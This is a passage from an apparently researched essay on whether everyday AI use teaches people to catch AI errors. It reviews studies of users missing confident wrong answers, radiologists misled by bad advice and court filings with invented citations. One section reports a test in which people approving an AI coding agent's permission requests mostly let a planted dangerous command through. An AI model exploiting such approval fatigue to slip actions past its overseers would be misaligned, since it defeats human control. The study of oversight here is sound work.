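If the effect is real, it is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Berlin students, who kept checking for a whole session after one early failure. One possible reason for the difference is that the programmers' obvious faults came with a failed check and an explanation, which may have taught some of them to expect a failed check whenever something was wrong.

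### Failures that users let pass

Records of real conversations cover far more people, but they contain only what users typed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user reacted to it.

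The study found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In another 12%, the failure was plain from what the user wrote, and the rest were mixed. In one common pattern, the AI gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In another, the AI gave a plausible answer to a question the user had not asked.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that drew no reaction. Most conversations were a single message long, and someone who gets a useless answer may just close the window. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without a reaction fell to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to four newer models, which failed much less often. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still counted as having no reaction, but there were no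 users to react to the new answers.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), by the same researchers, examined whether people who are good at using AI do better. It used a model to rate each user's fluency in about 21,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, based on signs such as refining a request or questioning an answer. The fourth row of the table is the first row multiplied by the third.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
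|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that the user clearly reacted to | 12% | 59% |
| Failures with no sign of a reaction | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Failures with no reaction, per 100 conversations | About 21 | About 14 |
| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The most fluent users ran into more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks. They were also more likely to get something useful afterwards. But they did not comment on about 14 failures per 100 conversations, not very far below the 21 for the least fluent.

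This comparison is partly circular. The model rated users as fluent if they pushed back against the AI, and rated failures as visible if the user pushed back. Fluent users' failures would therefore look more visible even if these users were no better at noticing errors. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but these controls do not remove the overlap between the two ratings.

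Fluency also differs from experience, and because the chats were anonymous, nobody knows how long each person had been using AI. The share of highly fluent users was very low in 2023 and stayed that way for the next two years. If everyday use reliably taught this skill, one might expect the share to grow, but new users kept arriving and could have hidden improvement among existing ones.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026 found that people who had used its chatbot Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations than newer users, and differences in task or country did not explain the gap. Anthropic says that people may learn by doing, or that early adopters may simply be more sophisticated. But a conversation may succeed because no error occurred, so the result is little evidence of whether experience helps people catch errors.

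### Approving and interrupting an agent

Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provide more direct evidence about supervision, because the agent can ask users to approve its actions and users can interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes figures Anthropic released in February 2026. New users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

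Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve one step at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experience teaches people where to direct their attention, which is much of the argument against early restriction.

But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and other users stopped it because they already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% share is the same for beginners and experienced users, beginners corrected the agent or added context in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 2.9%.

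Even that rise could have other causes. Experienced users set more ambitious tasks, which probably give the agent more chances to go wrong, and people who were bad at supervising it may have given up before their 750th session. More importantly, nobody counted the errors that users let through, so we can't tell whether experienced users caught a larger share of errors or just had more to catch.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later set of figures, including a test with a known right answer. It reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, which may be reasonable because most requests are for routine, safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

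A research firm tested whether people read the permission requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

These testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline would be expected if each safe request rewards people for clicking "yes". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and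 they similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

### Learning from errors in plain view

Feedback may not be enough either. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied what people do after seeing exactly how often an AI tool fails. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated ones.

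Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction rules made it sensible to bid what that chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Bid that would match the tool's record | Average bid |
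|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People relied on the tool less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20 cents. The smaller drop was partly reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and success depended partly on the instructions participants had to write themselves.

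People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on complicated ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising.

This experiment measured how much participants relied on the AI, not how well they detected its errors, since they did not have to find the errors themselves. A clerk who learns that 3 in 10 summaries were wrong, but not which ones or why, has a reason to use the tool less but no better idea of where to look for errors.

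### Which kinds of use can build the skill

Everyday use is most likely to teach people to catch errors when they soon learn which outputs were wrong and what was wrong with them. They also need to encounter errors often enough to notice patterns, and to know the subject well enough to understand the evidence. These conditions depend more on the work than on how many hours people spend using AI.

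A programmer whose code crashes gets fast, accurate feedback, but only about errors that cause crashes, and so may become good at spotting only those errors. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing fraud. People with years of AI experience are probably uneven in the same way, and may not know which of their hunches to trust.

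An office can improve the feedback clerks get by choosing some AI summaries at random and comparing them in full with the originals. If clerks check only the summaries that look suspicious, they never learn about errors in the ones that look fine. Random checking is slow when errors are rare. If 2% of summaries are faulty and the office checks 100, it will find about two faulty ones, so clerks would need to share what they find.

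Some kinds of AI use therefore build knowledge and not just complacency, but many others probably don't. The clerk who spent two years trying AI, checking the results and sometimes finding mistakes had unusually good conditions for learning, and a ban would have taken away that practice. A colleague who read AI summaries every day but never opened a transcript would have lost much less.

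## Whether restriction protects the skill that checking requires

Clerks under a ban lose practice with AI, but they gain practice at the work itself, which may make them better at checking. The strongest case for early restriction has three premises:

1. Checking AI output takes domain skill.
2. People build domain skill by doing the work unaided.
3. People who use AI early do less of that work.

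If all three are true, restricting AI should produce better checkers, at least among novices.

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry long before ChatGPT in *Ironies of Automation*, which described industrial plants where operators had switched from running the process to watching a computer run it. They were supposed to take over when something went wrong, which is when the job is hardest, but they no longer got the daily practice that had made them good at it. Bainbridge thought that knowledge of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people who had only heard it explained in a classroom would neither understand nor remember much of it.

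When Bainbridge wrote in 1983, automated plants still worked fairly well, perhaps because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand. She warned that later operators could not be expected to have the same skill. A law firm today may face a similar problem if its partners learned to read precedents before 2022 but its trainees have always used a chatbot for this.

Bainbridge's point about classrooms also supports the case against restriction. If people learn how an industrial plant behaves only by operating it and seeing the results, they probably have to learn how an AI system fails by using it, too.

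### How much domain skill checking takes

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers who knew Python best fixed the most silent defects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a much larger dataset of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate how much the user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert, and to judge whether the user succeeded. A success counted as verified if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests.

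| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Sessions that hit trouble and ended with the user giving up | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

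These figures compare sessions with the same kind of task, estimated value, subject and month, so experts did not do better just by choosing different work. But the ratings of expertise and success are not independent, because both come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, so someone whose session was going badly for other reasons could easily look like a novice.

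A session can also count as a verified success even if nobody caught an error, because code can pass its tests despite a silent defect. The data therefore support the first premise only loosely.

Two details still help in deciding whom to restrict. Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not of programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. If checking follows the same pattern, learners would need restrictions only until they were competent, which takes much less time than mastering a field.

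### Learning a programming library with and without AI

The best test of the other two premises is a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and had them learn it. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

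The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference was statistically significant, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), although Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break down the results by question type. Debugging is the skill on the quiz closest to what a checker does.

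The researchers think the group without AI learned more because it made more mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Many of the extra errors were specific to the Trio library, and people had to understand Trio to fix them. This supports the view that people learn to check work from their own failures. However, the assistant could do both tasks correctly, so its users probably saw few AI failures and had little chance to learn from those instead.

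People differed widely in how they used the assistant, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
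| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. Those who relied on the assistant to find their mistakes learned least and took longest. These results could support letting trainees ask AI for explanations but not for finished work. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may learn more anyway. Testing the idea would require assigning the kind of use at random.

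The experiment was also short. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Nobody tested whether either group could later find errors in code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies suggest that employers may find it hard to enforce a restriction on trainees. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to make sure people complied. A trainee who secretly has AI do the work gets no unaided practice, but the employer believes the trainee is getting it.

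Other studies mostly agree that AI can get in the way of learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves performance while people use it but leaves their unaided ability the same or lower, with the effect depending a good deal on how the help is designed. It adds that the evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

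Some people may learn well with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Signs of AI use in practice went with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers suggest that qualifying for these contests selects for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, a firm could test trainees without AI and restrict its use only for those who aren't learning. But the study was not an experiment, and elite competitors may differ from trainee lawyers in many other ways.

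### Whether experienced doctors lose their skill

The evidence so far concerns people learning something new. Experienced practitioners already have domain skill, so restricting AI would help them only if using it weakens that skill. The best-known evidence that it does comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

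*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 after it.

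The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected, according to The Hospitalist. On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' unaided rate before they had AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been rushing, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own. Without comparison centres that never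 introduced AI, nobody can separate these explanations. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal and not as evidence that any loss of skill lasts. A Norwegian trial has since tested that more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

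| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline.

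The trials' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less skilled, and they would not need a long ban to recover.

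The Norwegian result is less reassuring about learners. The seven less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and gained more experience during it. They might have improved more without AI, but the trial had no group that trained without it. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

Colonoscopy may understate what happens when AI takes over more of the work, because there the AI marks spots on a screen and leaves most of the examination to the doctor. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then relied on automation for most of their careers. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but they were much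 worse at keeping track of where they were and at recognising failed instruments. Macnamara and colleagues warn that experts may not notice such a decline, because they are still doing the job and the results still look good.

### Keeping skill without keeping AI away

If experienced people lose skills because they stop practising, they can get practice without giving up AI. Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, training them on a simulator. Some regulators already require something similar. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite US rules that require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every three months.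 Neither requirement limits how much automation people use the rest of the time.

Employers may not arrange enough practice on their own. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. The better the checker, the less an extra hour of human practice adds while it is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors on a normal day, compared with 86.8% for the one with the worst. When the checker first breaks down, the first organisation catches only 21.5% and the second 75.0%. These numbers come from assumptions, not real workplaces, but they show how a sensible decision to save money on practice could leave an employer badly prepared for a failure.

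Starting to retrain people after the failure may be too late. Suppose that people lose a share d of their skill in each period without practice, and that training takes n periods to have an effect. To stay at or above a required level R in the meantime, they must start with a level K such that:

K × (1 − d)^(n − 1) ≥ R

If they lose 10% per period and training takes four periods, K must be at least R divided by 0.9³, or about 1.37 times R, so the office would need at least about 37% more skill in reserve than the minimum it can tolerate.

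A ban would keep experienced staff in practice too, but with greater drawbacks. They would lose the AI's help, which can be considerable. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. They would also see fewer of the AI's failures, although they are the people most likely to understand what went wrong.

For learners, the case for protecting unaided practice is much stronger. Researchers at the University of Bath (2026) propose "learning vaults", protected settings where people learn the basics of a task before handing any of it to AI. They have not tested this proposal, but it fits the results of the programming experiment. It restricts AI only for certain work at a certain stage, so a trainee could draft memos without AI in the morning and look for errors in AI-written ones in the afternoon.

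Years of experience don't reliably show who counts as a learner. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been programming for at least seven years and were novices only at Trio, yet average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. A rule that restricts AI use by junior staff would therefore miss a senior lawyer who moves from tax to immigration law, and might hold back a junior one who already knows the subject well.

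### Necessary but not sufficient

Mitchell and colleagues call robust domain knowledge a prerequisite for taking over when automation fails. Spotting some AI errors, such as misread precedents, also requires this knowledge, but anyone can catch an invented case by trying to look it up.

Domain skill is not enough to catch AI errors, even where it is necessary. Flawed advice misled some of the Berlin students and the physicians in Pakistan, and it misled very experienced radiologists when they thought it came from an AI. These people mostly had the knowledge to see the error but did not look closely enough, or trusted the AI over their own judgement.

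A simple model separates the two requirements. Let a be the chance that a person properly examines a faulty passage, and s the chance that they recognise the error if they do. The chance of catching the error is:

a × s

Domain skill mainly raises s. Experience of AI failures mainly raises a, when people find out about the failures. If s or a is zero, raising the other doesn't help.

Suppose the clerk who was barred from AI examines 40% of faulty passages and recognises 80% of the errors in them, catching 32% overall. The clerk who used AI examines 70% but recognises only half the errors, catching 35%. Their results are almost equal, but a clerk who examined 70% and recognised 80% would catch 56%. These numbers are invented, and in reality domain skill also helps people decide where to look.

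Which clerk is better placed depends on which strength is quicker to acquire later. Two staged failures in a one-hour session made the Berlin students check more, whereas learning to read precedents well takes years. If novices could always learn about AI failures that quickly, they should learn the profession first and the AI afterwards, and an early ban would do them little harm. If learning about those failures takes hundreds of varied examples, as recognising AI-written text may, they would do better to start on both at once and do some of their work without AI. Experienced practitioners already know the profession, so they have little to gain from waiting to use AI.

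## Professions that took up AI early and late

If people learn to catch AI's errors by using it early, the professions that adopted it first should be better at this by now. Radiologists began using computer-aided detection in the late 1990s, and most programmers could use AI coding tools as soon as they appeared. Lawyers and teachers faced bans and warnings within months of ChatGPT's release.

| | When AI arrived | Early rules | How errors come to light | What researchers have measured about detection |
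|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code-completion tools from 2021, chatbots from late 2022 | Mostly permissive, with bans at some large firms | In seconds if a test fails, perhaps never if the tests miss the defect | In one small experiment, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects |
| Radiology | Computer-aided detection from 1998, more capable AI in recent years | Regulators approve devices, and radiologists may then use them | Months or years later, when a missed cancer causes symptoms or appears on the next scan | With wrong advice, radiologists rated 20–46% of mammograms correctly, depending on experience |
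| Law | Chatbots from late 2022 | Court orders and firm bans from 2023 | Within weeks if an opponent looks up an invented case, perhaps never if the lawyer has misread a real one | A count of failures that reached a judge, but no detection rate |
| Teaching | Chatbots from late 2022 | Bans on students, a few of which also covered teachers | Seldom, unless a student confesses | Teachers could not pick out ChatGPT's essays, and university markers missed 94% of AI-written exam submissions |

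Readers can't use the last column to rank the professions, because researchers gave each one a different task and gave lawyers none. But each profession's history is relevant to part of the argument.

### Software: heavy use and fast feedback

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents do so daily, and about a third of daily AI users use it for at least four hours a day. Someone who uses AI that much probably uses it more in a month or two than a once-a-week user does in years.

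(These figures are approximate. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.)

Developers also get faster feedback than the other three professions, except on silent defects. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues left most of these defects in place.

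As developers used AI more, they said they trusted it less. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives slightly different figures for the same survey, with 33% trusting AI's accuracy and 46% distrusting it. Trust may have fallen partly because developers learned from experience, but their distrust doesn't show that they can spot AI failures, since a developer can be equally suspicious of good and bad code.

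A year later, trust seemed to have come back. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. Most or all of that jump could come from a change in the answers on offer:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
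| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes every respondent except those who chose the last option, "do not trust," or were unsure. Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk work counts as trusting it in 2026, but could easily have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy. So these surveys can't show whether developers' trust changed.

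The most popular answer describes a sensible policy, but developers may not follow it. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in 2026 and found that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it (adding it to a project's permanent record).

Surveys also ask about time spent fixing AI code, which sounds like a closer measure of skill. Stack Overflow says 66% of developers in 2025 were spending more time fixing "almost right" code, and 45% named such code as a frustration. ADTmag reverses these figures, with 66% frustrated by almost-right output and 45.2% by slower debugging. ADTmag's version matches the survey's results section, so it is probably correct. In a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI code, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch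 KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to about a quarter in one year.

The hours developers spend fixing AI output show that they find errors, but not what share of the errors they find. A team that finds nine faults in ten and a team that finds three in ten could both complain about the extra work, which also grows when AI writes more of the code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) says that engineering leaders in Atlassian's survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Errors may be getting past the developers and reaching their managers, or managers may just use AI a lot for their own work.

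Developers seem selective about where they use AI. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% for debugging, but only 20% for deploying, running or troubleshooting live systems. Choosing tasks on which errors are easy to catch could be one of the most useful things people learn from experience. An experiment in which everyone gets the same six tasks wouldn't measure this skill. But company rules about live systems could produce the same pattern, as could ordinary caution in people who have learned nothing specific about AI.

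### Radiology: decades of marked mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to look at again. US regulators approved the first system for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use soon afterwards. Radiologists therefore had both permission and a financial incentive to use AI early, which makes them the best available case for the idea that long contact with it builds skill.

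The early systems failed often and visibly. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) used mammograms from 120 women whom radiologists had originally passed as healthy. Cancer appeared in 31 of them before their next screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in only about half of these 31, and it marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer. A radiologist using it would have regularly dismissed false marks, but would have learned of an unmarked cancer much later, if at all. If people learn only about the failures they experience, as the Berlin students did, these radiologists would have become good at ignoring marks but no better at searching unmarked areas.

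Nineteen radiologists read the mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women for more tests in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women (their criterion fell from about 0.71 to 0.45) but were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. This calculation pools all the readers, and the cases were unusually hard because every cancer had already been missed.

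Larger studies of everyday screening also found no clear benefit from CAD. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women after the change, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by almost a fifth, without a clear gain in cancers found. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined more than 600,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD.

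Lehman and colleagues also studied 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time. They caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Complacency would explain this if they searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing, although nobody recorded where they looked. Years of using an unreliable tool evidently did not protect them as a group. But Lehman and colleagues did not compare radiologists with ten years of CAD use to those with one, so experience could still have had a smaller benefit.

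Newer systems are much better. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. They also did 44% less reading and did not recall more healthy women. This counts against the premise that knowledge survives a change of model, because someone who learned in 2003 that most marks mean nothing would now do harm by dismissing them.

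### Years in radiology and years with AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known test of how radiologists handle wrong AI advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. They chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

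The closest recent follow-up is an experiment in Turkey. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate either fitted the experts' view or was 33 to 80 percentage points away from the one that did. In the table, the German figures are for BI-RADS ratings, and the Turkish figures are for decisions about what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy.

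| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Germany, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Germany, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Turkey, early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Turkey, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both countries, but in Germany even the most experienced group got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged them to trust the supposed AI, much as an hour of faultless practice did in Berlin. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, mentions this kind of result when it questions the hope that humans and AI will catch each other's errors.

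Surprisingly, the Turkish trainees resisted bad advice better than the German veterans, most likely because the Turkish cases were written reports with no images. The trainees only had to reason from findings already described in the reports, whereas the Germans first had to see the findings themselves. The Turkish experiment also had no cases without AI advice, so the early-stage trainees' 32-point drop combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice would have given them.

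The trainees also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Among advanced trainees, the median was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones. Among early-stage trainees, the medians were 4 and 3. These ratings are much more informative than a general question about trust because they show that the advanced trainees could tell sound estimates from wrong ones. The advanced trainees had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the obvious explanation is that they knew more radiology. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues included training level and type of case in their statistical model, but not how much each trainee had used AI.

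In a third experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. The AI's false alarms strongly affected inexperienced readers, who rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

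None of these experiments compares radiologists who have used AI for years with equally senior ones who haven't. In most hospitals, radiologists who have spent longer reading scans have also had more time to encounter AI. To separate the two kinds of experience, researchers would need senior radiologists from hospitals that never bought AI and junior ones from hospitals that use it every day. Until then, the results support the importance of domain skill but don't show whether experience with AI also matters.

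### Law: a count of failures that reached a judge

Lawyers have faced restrictive rules for most of the time they have had generative AI, and courts are still adding requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most often fake citations. It listed about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin had identified 1,398 cases by May 2026. The total was 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal software company.

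These totals average about five new cases a day both before and after May 2026, so the rapid acceleration of 2025 seems to have stopped. Lawyers may be getting better at checking, or models may be inventing fewer cases. Judges may also have become too used to the problem to write about it, or the one man who adds the cases may have reached the most he can add in a day.

The database can't show how good lawyers are at catching AI failures, because it leaves out those who find an invented case before filing. It also leaves out filings that fooled everyone, since Charlotin includes, with some exceptions, only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. And many of the people in it aren't lawyers. When Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded the US cases in October 2025, 160 involved people representing themselves.

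### What is known about the lawyers

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed the 114 US cases that involved lawyers or paralegals. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were solo practices and 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT, 6 involved Westlaw tools and 3 involved Lexis tools.

The two most useful facts for the argument about restriction would be how much each lawyer had used AI before and what rules their firm had at the time. Pfefferkorn had no data on either, and nobody else seems to have collected any. She reports that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. This fits the idea that inexperienced users are the ones who get caught, although lawyers facing a fine have good reason to plead ignorance.

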